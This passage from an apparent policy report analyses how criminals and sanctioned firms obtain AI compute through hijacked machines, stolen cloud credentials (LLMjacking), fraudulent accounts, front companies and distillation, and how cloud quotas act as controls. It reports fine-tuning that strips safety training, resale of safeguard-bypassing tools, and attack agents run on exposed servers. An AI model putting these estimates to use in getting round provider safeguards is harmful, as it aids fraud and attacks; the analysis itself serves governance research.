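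Beyond that, the thief has to split the model between machines, as Pluralis did, and accept the extra traffic and delay. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 terabytes for its training state, so a single copy would fill at least 70 16-gigabyte graphics cards. If any owner switched off their computer, training on that copy would pause until another machine took over its part.

Few gaming computers would qualify even for the network that trained Pluralis-8B. A botnet that infected Steam users at random would have to infect about 43 computers to find one with the necessary 24-gigabyte graphics card. Most would also have too little main memory. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes, and 79% of the computers in the November survey had 16 or 32.

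## Fine-tuning and running models on hijacked machines

A 16-gigabyte gaming card can train a model with at most 1 billion parameters, but it can run one with more than 20 billion. Running a model requires memory only for its parameters and some working data, and the user can compress each parameter to half a byte, a thirty-second of the memory that training needs per parameter. Fine-tuning also takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. A thief who downloads an open-weight model and only fine-tunes and runs it therefore needs few chips and little coordination between them. This is the most realistic way to misuse hijacked machines for AI, but it matters only if the model is dangerous and the thief couldn't easily have run it without those machines.

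### How little fine-tuning takes

Suppose a thief wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 novels. The usual formula for training compute gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

a little over one H100-day. At the prices Oligo gives for A100s, renting the hardware would cost roughly $300 to $400. If the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster really had 150 A100s, it could have finished the job in under 40 minutes.

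Memory is more of a constraint than speed. A thief who fine-tunes every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 16 bytes of memory for each one, or 1.12 terabytes in total, which takes at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Two ordinary AI servers with eight H100s each would be enough, and would finish in about two hours.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021, needs much less. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

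**W′ = W + B × A**

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. B might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. The 16 is the rank of the correction. The method works because a modest change in a model's behaviour rarely needs a correction of higher rank.

For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, the corrections total about 200 million numbers, and their training state occupies about 3 gigabytes. The original parameters must still be in memory, but they take up 2 bytes each instead of 16, or half a byte if compressed.

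| Job with a 70-billion-parameter model | Memory | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune every parameter | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| Fine-tune with LoRA at 16-bit precision | 143 GB | 2 |
| Fine-tune with LoRA, compressed to 4 bits | 38 GB | 1 |
| Run at 16-bit precision | 140 GB | 2 |
| Run compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 |

These figures leave out the memory for intermediate results, which depends on how much text the model handles at once. Even so, the compressed version of LoRA can fit on a 48-gigabyte card such as the A6000, which SOCRadar reported was in machines hijacked in the first ShadowRay campaign. A single A6000 would need at least five days to process 100 million tokens.

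Fine-tuning on the 100 million tokens mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows, because they are only about one part in 150,000 of the text DeepSeek-V3 learned from. That is enough to remove a model's safety training, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed. Adding substantial new skills usually takes much more computation, often through reinforcement learning, which scattered machines can help with. Many thieves wouldn't need to fine-tune at all, because other people have already published versions of popular models that rarely refuse a request.

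### Why running a model suits scattered machines

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Chips usually achieve a lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train, because they have to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. At 10% utilisation, a cautious guess, two H100s would produce

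2 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.1 ÷ (1.4 × 10^11) ≈ 1,400 tokens per second,

or about 120 million tokens a day.

Each request to a model is a separate job, so a thief with 50 machines can put a copy of the model on each and send every request to whichever machine is free. The copies never exchange updates, and the text going in and out is only a few kilobytes per second, whereas a volunteer's machine in Pluralis-8B might have to exchange 113 megabits per second. If an owner recovers a machine, the thief loses only the answers that machine was generating and can send those requests to another one. The losses that Rahman calculates for scattered training therefore don't apply.

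The strongest open-weight models are harder to run on hijacked machines because they tend to be much larger. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, slightly more than eight H100s have combined. To run a model that size, a thief would need very good servers or would have to compress it further and lose some quality.

### Stolen access to hosted models

Most of the evidence that criminals steal AI computing power concerns models that somebody else is already running. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to look for access to ten AI services, apparently so that they could resell it. Brucato estimated what such a theft could cost a victim from the price of Anthropic's Claude 2 and the most that Amazon's cloud would let a customer use:

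(500,000 tokens per minute ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 regions = $46,080 per day.

Nobody is known to have received this bill, which assumes that the thief uses the full quota in four regions around the clock. The same assumptions give 2.9 billion tokens a day, enough to keep about 47 H100s busy if the model had 70 billion parameters. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 2. By coincidence, 47 H100s is also the upper limit for the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster.

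Actual bills have since become much larger. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated this year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the Google Cloud report's finding that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some organisations and reached $1 million at others before anyone cut off the intruders. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the victim had never switched on the AI services it was paying for.

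The worst single case involved a service that resold stolen access for about $60 a month. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of the service's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, which suggests long tasks rather than short questions.

The price of the stolen access gives a rough estimate of the hardware behind it. At Oligo's rental prices, $1 million would pay for 30,000 to 40,000 A100s for eight hours. The real number must be far lower, because the price of using a model also covers its development and the seller's profit. But if hardware accounted for even a tenth of the price, the thief was using 3,000 to 4,000 A100s, more than 20 times as many as the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster could have had. Stolen access may divert more AI computing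 power than any known break-in to a cluster, though only for a few hours and only to run models the provider offers.

Resellers now make up an organised market. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026. A fuller version of the research (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) attributes these sessions to several groups, although some accounts credit them all to this one operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign seeking ways into companies' internal systems. Because the sessions were attempts against decoys, they indicate how actively criminals are looking for AI servers but not how much computing power they have found.

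Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces a 2026 study by the security company Fortinet of a single compromised Amazon account. Someone with a leaked administrator key had subscribed the account to paid models and run them at the owner's expense. Fortinet quotes losses of $46,000 and $100,000 a day, but those figures come from earlier research, not this case. Fortinet also explains that a hijacker's requests look the same to the cloud service as the owner's, so investigators need some other sign, such as an unfamiliar user or location.

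CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* covers Sysdig's follow-up research from later in 2024, which found that thieves mostly used the models for role-play. Some people used stolen access to get around bans and sanctions. This defeats a control, since the provider would have refused them as customers, but it gives them the same product that ordinary customers have.

### Exposed servers and automated attacks

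Many organisations also run open-weight models on their own servers, and some leave those servers open to the internet. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed copies of Ollama across more than 130 countries. Ollama is a program for running models, and PoeLLM also targeted it. Nobody has published what chips these servers have, and many probably run only small models.

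In June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use one such server to run an automated hacking tool. The tool was designed to examine a target, look for known weaknesses and try to break in, with the model deciding what to do at each stage. It ran for about 15 hours over four sessions, and its developer kept adding to it.

All the targets were practice systems on private networks, and Clark accepts that the developer's intentions are unclear and might be legitimate. The case shows that stolen inference can help someone develop an attack tool, but not that anyone has used this tool against a real victim.

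The tool requested at least seven models from the server. Three were commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer, probably left over from when the developer used paid services. The other four were open-weight models. One was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama with its safeguards removed, and the other three had between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so the developer could have run the three smaller models without stealing anything.

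Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes several other operators who connected hacking agents to exposed AI servers, including one who did so on 19 March 2026, nearly three months before Sysdig's case. One operator had given the agent a live target, and another had loaded attack tools but not yet used them.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October the security company Symantec found an agent built to carry out a whole attack without human help. The agent took over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). An agent like this can use one victim's computing power to find the next victim, so its operator pays very little for each additional attack. But this agent had the same aims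 as the miners in the ShadowRay and PoeLLM campaigns.

Most people who find an exposed server seem to want free AI rather than a tool for attacks. In an experiment described in the blog post *LLMjacking* (2026), a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, as a powerful AI server. It received 113,000 requests in a month, though only 23% of the traffic was aimed at finding or exploiting its AI abilities. Visitors tried to use it to process technical documents and social media data, write erotic novels and reach Anthropic's models. None of them tried to take control of the machine. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* nevertheless expects LLMjacking to reach an industrial scale, by analogy with cryptojacking, which it says grew by 20% in 2025.

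### A botnet that may not exist

In July 2026, the security company Flare reported an underground advertisement for software called Mycelium, which would turn a botnet into an AI service. The seller said it could sort infected machines by their resources, such as a graphics card, a locally installed model or stolen access to a paid model (Morag, 2026, *Mycelium Framework*). It would then send difficult tasks to the machines with access to the best models, and bulk work such as drafting spam to the weaker machines.

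Flare saw only an advertisement for this botnet, though the title of Morag's report calls it the "First Ever Witnessed AI-as-a-Service Botnet". The seller provided no code and no proof that the software worked. Flare searched other underground sources and found no further trace of it, and Morag acknowledges that the advertisement may be fake.

Morag argues that every advertised feature is technically feasible and that criminals already use most of them separately. That is plausible, since inference divides easily between machines. But keeping thousands of infected computers working as a reliable service is much harder than combining these features in an advertisement. Mycelium is evidence that someone thinks criminals would pay for such a botnet. The advertisement describes running existing models, not training new ones.

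### Safeguards, logs and the lag of open-weight models

The danger of stolen inference depends heavily on whose model the thief is using. If the thief has stolen access to a closed model, the provider can still refuse requests, examine suspicious activity and cut off the account. Resale customers notice when access is cut off. The $60 service announced several outages, and Markovic says these probably happened because victims had discovered the theft and cancelled their keys.

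These protections are imperfect. A thief can try to trick a closed model into answering, as any customer can, and any suspicious request will seem to come from the victim. The victim's records may also lack detail. Red Sky Alliance notes that Amazon's service doesn't log the details of model requests unless the customer turns that feature on.

A stolen machine running an open-weight model has none of these protections. The thief can choose a version without safety training, no AI company sees the requests, and nobody can withdraw the model. An exposed server is almost as useful to the thief, who may be limited to the models its owner installed but doesn't have to get past a provider's safeguards. Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server is, almost by definition, not watching it. The owner might at most notice that the machine is unusually busy.

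The thief has this freedom only with an older or weaker model, unless they have also stolen a closed model's parameters. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face by July 2026, so if that lag holds, open-weight models with similar skills should appear around early 2027.

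Some open-weight models are probably dangerous enough already. Clark cites research in which a capable model, given descriptions of known software flaws, exploited 87% of the flaws in a test set without human help. Such warnings go back about two years, which is more than enough time for open-weight models to have caught up with the closed models of that period.

The lag of six or seven months applies only to the best open-weight models, which are often too big for a hijacked server with one graphics card, let alone a gaming computer. A thief limited to a model of 8 billion parameters is further behind the frontier than that, so the machines that are easiest to hijack tend to run the least dangerous models.

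### When theft is worth the trouble

Fine-tuning and running models is so cheap that hijacking machines to do it may hardly be worthwhile. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model costs a few hundred dollars, and renting an A100 to run it costs less than $100 a day. A criminal who can hijack machines can usually afford that. Smaller models can be fine-tuned and run on a gaming computer.

Hijacking machines offers some anonymity. A customer who rents an A100 leaves a name and a payment record, which police may later use to connect the customer to an attack. Someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't leave those records either, so this advantage matters mainly to people who need more hardware than they can discreetly buy, or who live where AI chips are hard to get.

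The calculation changes when someone wants to run thousands of agents at once. Suppose that 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second, using a 70-billion-parameter model. At 10% utilisation, they would need

10,000 × 50 × (1.4 × 10^11) ÷ (9.9 × 10^13) ≈ 710 H100s.

This is almost exactly the computing power of the hypothetical fleet of 2,300 A100s on hijacked Ray servers. That fleet would have struggled to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, because its machines were scattered and had too little memory for training. Neither problem matters much for running agents, since each server would run its own compressed copy of the model and handle four or five agents. The size of the fleet is still a guess, and agents also read a lot of text, which takes extra computation. Even so, scattered machines are far better suited to running many agents than to training a model.

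The thief would also need the machines for less time. A 100-day training run requires replacing lost machines throughout, but a wave of automated attacks or fraud might be over in a week. Renting 2,300 A100s for that week would cost between $1.2 million and $1.5 million, and a cloud company would have to accept a large and rather suspicious customer. Stealing the computing power would save enough money to matter to most criminal groups. Sugue reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warns of this sort of use, describing "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" powered by stolen access.

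A thief could run a similar number of agents on a hosted model by stealing credentials, without hijacking any machines. In a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike investigated, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to Business Standard. A hosted service gives the thief a better model and far more hardware than most botnets could supply, but the provider can stop all the agents at once by cancelling the stolen credentials. Stopping 10,000 agents on 2,300 hijacked servers would require finding most of the servers or the machine that directs them.

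It is less clear that such a thief would be evading a compute rule. None of the thresholds now in force counts inference, so a company that lawfully rented the same chips to run the same agents would not have to report doing so. Even under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, servers that answer separate requests might not count as a single cluster. The thief does escape the cloud company's customer checks and, if the thief is under sanctions, the export controls on AI chips.

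## False identities and front companies used to rent AI chips

Intruders can use only the hardware their victims own, but a cloud company can supply thousands of linked AI chips, and it wants customers. Anyone who can't buy chips therefore has a good reason to try renting them. People do this in three ways, which are easily confused because all three can give computing power to people a government wants to keep it from.

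A fraudster opens an account under a stolen or invented identity and never intends to pay. This is theft, and US prosecutors have charged it as wire fraud.

A front company is a real business that pays its bills but hides who benefits. Using one to rent chips wouldn't normally be considered theft, because the provider loses no money.

A company that cannot buy chips because of export controls may also rent them openly under its own name.

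The law on the last two has been changing. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经), explains that a Chinese company could then rent chips in South-East Asia without breaking US export rules, because those rules mainly covered goods that cross borders. It lists three things that did break the law: renting controlled chips without permission while on a US trade or sanctions blacklist, using an offshore shell company and false papers to hide the real customer from the provider, and smuggling the chips into China. A front company therefore broke the law mainly by lying to the provider, but one acting for a blacklisted company also broke the export or sanctions rules.

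On 6 November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described open rental as a loophole in American law. Ten days later, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported a US rule aimed at closing it. A rental that was lawful in October may now breach that rule, depending on its terms. All known cases of open rental predate the rule.

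### Customers who never meant to pay

The best-documented fraudster is Charles Parks, a Nebraska man who promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert. Between January and August 2021, he took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* puts the losses at $2.5 million for one provider and over $969,000 for the other, and says the providers were probably Amazon and Microsoft.

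Parks registered accounts under various names, including those of two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. Prosecutors said in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) that he persuaded the providers to raise his service levels and defer his bills, and deflected their questions about unpaid balances. The Record reports that he opened five accounts at one provider, and twice began using a new one within a day of a suspension. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

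How much AI could Parks have trained instead? If he had spent the whole $3.5 million on A100s at the $3 to $4 an hour that Oligo gives, he would have had about 0.9 to 1.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a million hours yields

10^6 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is close to the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and more than the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when Parks began. Parks had no known accomplices, and the computing power he obtained by defrauding two of the world's largest companies was enough, in theory, to train a recent leading model.

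In practice he probably couldn't have trained one. The total averages 150 to 200 A100s over eight months, or about 47 to 63 H100-equivalents. According to the indictment, he launched tens of thousands of machines with GPUs, but that is a running total over many months and several accounts. Nobody has published which chips they had, and some of the $3.5 million covered storage and ordinary processors. Separate machines that come and go also suit mining much better than training.

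Parks mined about 28 cents' worth of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing. An honest customer would lose money at that rate, so a provider that sees heavy mining has reason to suspect that nobody will pay the bill. Training AI models doesn't raise the same suspicion, because many honest customers do it.

PurpleUrchin, a mining operation that the security company Sysdig uncovered in 2022, used far more accounts and took far less computing power from each. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how it exploited the free trials that companies offer to software developers, a practice known as freejacking. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that it also left bills unpaid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Freejacking Campaign By PurpleUrchin Bypasses Captchas* reports the team's count of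 more than 130,000 accounts across services such as Heroku, Togglebox and GitHub.

Free trials of this kind usually come with ordinary processors. If all 130,000 accounts had supplied two processor cores each at the same time, the 260,000 cores would have been a little over twice as many as ARCHER had, and equal in computing power to about a dozen H100s. The real figure must be much lower, because the operators created the accounts over a long period and providers kept closing them.

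Storm-2139 is often mentioned alongside these cases, but its members used the stolen credentials of real customers rather than inventing fake ones. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they resold access to hosted models along with tools for bypassing the safeguards. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and later named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the network of generating thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The harm to those people was serious, but the images took very little computing. If each took ten seconds on one H100, ten thousand would take a little over a day.

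### Accounts opened to copy a model

The largest known use of false accounts in AI was to collect a model's answers rather than to rent chips. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They allegedly used the answers to distil Claude into their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

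The numbers have since grown about tenfold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
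| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, and that Moonshot did this through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the count for Alibaba has changed quickly. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a figure less than a fifth as large. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), supports the general picture and names six companies. But the advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models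 that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither came out until later in 2025.

Even if the counts are right, the accounts used fairly little computing power. If Claude took as much computing power to run as a 70-billion-parameter model, two H100s could produce about 1,400 tokens per second. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges would then have kept about 54 H100s busy for three months, with around 100 at the peak. Claude probably takes more computing power than that, and coding tasks often involve very long exchanges, so the true number may be several times higher, but that would still be small for a company of Alibaba's size.

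The answers are worth far more than the computing power. On the same assumption, they total 300 billion tokens, 3,000 times the 100 million in the fine-tuning example. Anthropic argues that distillation lets a company acquire abilities with much less computing power than developing them itself would take. If so, false accounts can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, though it still needs some to train the imitating model.

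Some of these accounts involve theft, because resellers pay with stolen cards or use stolen credentials. The three agencies also describe companies that pay for premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers, which the agencies say breaks the sellers' terms of use. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models without disclosing who owns the company. Anthropic believes that MiniMax did so to collect the conversations of the shell company's customers and train on them.

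### What a provider checks

A cloud company has five main ways to check who its customers are. Each catches some fraudsters, but a real company that has agreed to act for someone else can pass all five without lying, unless it is asked who will use the chips.

| Check | Whom it catches | Weakness against a complicit company |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Users of stolen cards, and people who don't pay | The company pays |
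| Documents | Invented people and businesses | The company exists and its papers are genuine |
| Ownership | Companies that a barred party openly owns | The legal owner may not be the one who benefits |
| Sanctions lists | People and companies already on the lists | The company is not on them |
| Behaviour | Miners, resellers and sudden heavy users | Training is what the company said it would do |

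Providers have the most reason to check that customers can pay, since they bear the loss from an unpaid bill. A front company that pays its bills undermines a government's policy but earns the provider money. A provider that asks too many questions may also lose business to one that asks fewer. This difference in incentives probably matters more than any technical weakness in the checks.

Ownership is the hardest thing to establish. Anthropic's ban on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies depends on knowing which companies those are, and the MiniMax shell had no obvious link to its parent. A company's address doesn't establish who owns it either. Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but according to 财经 it has told investors that over 99% of those chips end up elsewhere. Nvidia denies that this means they are diverted to China. Large cloud companies buy through Singapore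 and install the chips across the region, which could explain this innocently, but an investigator would have to pick out any front company from that ordinary trade.

Customers' behaviour reveals more about the misuse of hosted models than about the misuse of rented chips. Anthropic sees every question its customers send, so it can notice when thousands of accounts ask similar things. It can then require the account holders to prove their identity, and ban those who don't. The three agencies recommend that AI companies also look out for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, and share their findings with one another. A company that rents out chips sees much less, because the customer decides what to run on them and may have good commercial reasons to keep it private. Even if the company could tell that a customer was training a large model, this wouldn't reveal who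 would receive the model.

### Companies that rent what they cannot buy

Many Chinese companies could rent AI chips without deceiving anyone. People in the data-centre business told 财经 that a common arrangement was to train models on rented chips abroad and run them in China, where less powerful hardware was enough. The market they rented in had grown very quickly. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. If AI chips used all of that capacity, which they don't, it could power about 1.8 million H100s, assuming 25 megawatts for every 20,000 chips and not counting cooling.

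The most prominent case involves Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models on several tests. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round US export controls. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman credited the country's AI progress to its own scientific efforts and objected to politicising technology. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began in August to map how Chinese companies were legally renting such chips.

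Nobody has published the number of chips in the Thai cluster, but the size of the model gives a rough minimum. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes up about 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. Moonshot might have managed with fewer chips if it used newer ones with more memory or trained the model in a way that needed less. But training the model in a reasonable time would have taken many more chips than just loading it. If Kratsios is right, a company that could not buy the chips rented enough of them to train one of the world's better models.

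Companies seemed to expect the rules to tighten. Hess reports that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November. Less than a week later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent capacity abroad before Washington could restrict it.

The new rule may lead some of these customers to hide who they are. A company that used to rent under its own name now has to stop, rely on whatever chips it can get in its own country, or find someone to rent for it. Front companies were of limited use while renting openly was legal, but the rule makes them much more attractive.

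A new company can quickly win a supplier's trust if it has enough money to spend. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a company founded in 2023 to rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave it a sought-after endorsement within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Megaspeed's rapid growth doesn't make it a front, but Nvidia endorsed the company before it could have had any record of who its customers were.

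### Why paying gets more chips than not paying

The cases differ enormously in scale, although the figures rest on the assumptions already described and are only rough.

| Case | Did anyone pay? | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| PurpleUrchin | Mostly not | At most about 12 |
| Parks | No | 47 to 63 on average |
| Claude exchanges attributed to Alibaba | Partly | About 54 on average, perhaps several times more |
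| Alleged Moonshot cluster in Thailand | Yes | Probably well over 560 |

Of the customers in these cases who simply didn't pay, only Parks obtained enough computing power for even a modest training run, and he used it to mine cryptocurrency. He would have needed about 20 times as much to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. At Oligo's prices, a 100-day run of that size on 9,300 A100s would cost between $67 million and $89 million. The first month's bill alone would be at least $20 million, and a provider would be very unlikely to let a new customer continue without paying it.

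A fraudster's debt grows with every chip and every day, so the provider is more likely to notice a larger theft. Parks got as far as he did because his bills were deferred, and he still had to open new accounts. When a customer pays each invoice, the provider becomes more willing to supply a bigger cluster, reserve it for months and install fast connections between the chips. A paying customer can also get help from the provider's engineers when something breaks.

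At the same prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $670 million to $890 million, which is more than most criminals can pay. Large companies and some governments can afford that, and the money they would save by not paying would be small compared with the risk of losing the cluster halfway through a run. A gang that can't afford it can get only the small and short-lived amounts of computing power that fraud provides.

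A front company also leaves far more evidence than a fraudster. Somebody has to sign contracts, move tens of millions of dollars through banks and explain what the business does, and more people will wonder who is using a larger cluster. A government that finds out can order the provider to switch off all the chips at once. But a 100-day training run may finish before anyone asks, and by then the customer will have downloaded the model.

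## Cloud providers' chip quotas and abuse checks as working controls

A front company can rent thousands of AI chips only if a cloud company agrees to supply them. The large clouds set quotas on how much hardware each customer may run at once, and the quota for AI chips usually starts at zero. The clouds use quotas to avoid unpaid bills and share out scarce hardware, but in setting them they also decide who gets computing power for AI. A thief who hijacks a customer's account is bound by that account's quotas.

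### How a customer gets AI chips

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, counts quotas in processor cores and sets a separate one for each family of servers. The European cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of five cores for ordinary servers and none for servers with AI chips, so a new customer can't start an AI server until AWS raises the quota. AWS raises some quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows, and customers can ask for more. It advises customers with new accounts to use at least 90% of some quotas before they ask.

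Each quota covers one account in one region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. Google Cloud adds a worldwide limit, so a customer needs approval both for a given chip in a given region and for the total number of GPUs. Google offers no ordinary quota for Nvidia's H200, B200 and newer chips, so customers must commit to a contract in advance or accept preemptible machines. GPU quotas on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also start at zero cores.

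A quota permits a customer to use chips but doesn't guarantee that any will be available. Customers who need guaranteed access can reserve capacity, but on AWS reserved capacity counts towards the quota even when it is unused. The large cloud providers also offer alerts when a customer's usage or spending approaches a limit.

Cloud providers usually take a few days to review a request for a higher quota, and support staff may ask what the hardware is for, according to *Requesting Quota Increase*, part of the manual for SkyPilot, a program that runs jobs on several clouds. Requests for scarce chips can take longer. A reply to the question *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing* on Microsoft's support forum advises customers to apply one to three months ahead.

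Cloud providers sometimes refuse small customers any GPU quota. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a Google customer describes requesting one modest GPU for a Korean speech program, expecting it to cost $35 to $140 a month, and being refused automatically. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, another customer, miend, had a long record of paying bills, but Google's sales staff said they couldn't help because the project was personal. Both complaints come from people who were refused, so they don't show how often this happens.

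### Why the clouds ration chips

Microsoft says it uses quotas to prevent "budget overruns due to fraud" and to stay within its capacity. AWS's *Service Limits* (2020) mentions attackers who try to run up a customer's bill. Google wants to stop one customer's sudden demand from crowding out others.

Microsoft also describes a quota as "a credit limit", which fits because cloud companies usually supply computing first and bill for it later. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, put the price of an AWS server with eight A100s at $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month. A new customer who ran ten of them for a month and disappeared would leave a debt of $236,000. Parks, the Nebraska fraudster, cost his two providers about 15 times that much. Cryptocurrency mining makes this kind of fraud more tempting because it turns unpaid computing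 directly into money.

*New startups can't acquire cloud resources*, a founder's complaint, says that providers assume the owner of a new account can't pay because the account has no payment history. That is unfair to honest start-ups, but the provider has no easy way to tell them from people like Parks.

### Licensing without a law

Suppose a new company wants to rent a thousand H100s for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for high-impact models. The company would not have to notify the European Commission, but it would have to persuade a cloud company to supply the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) observes that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already vet customers to make sure they can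 pay.

Cloud providers' chip quotas are in effect a form of compute governance. A private company decides who gets chips before anyone uses them, and it can refuse a request without a statute or a court order. Quotas apply from the first chip, while the laws now in force mostly rely on developers to report themselves, and only above very high thresholds.

However, the reviewer mainly checks whether the customer will pay and whether the account looks abusive. The three companies explain their quotas in terms of cost, capacity, fraud and abuse, and don't mention dangerous models. A reviewer can therefore refuse a hobbyist a single chip but approve a thousand for a rich customer with a plausible business plan, who can use them to train almost anything.

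Smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and marketplaces where owners rent out spare chips, may apply different standards. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined the privacy policies of large and small providers, including the chip-rental companies CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack, and found that providers typically collect names, payment details and the locations from which customers connect. But a provider can collect all this and still accept nearly everyone. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among others.

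### What a hijacked account inherits

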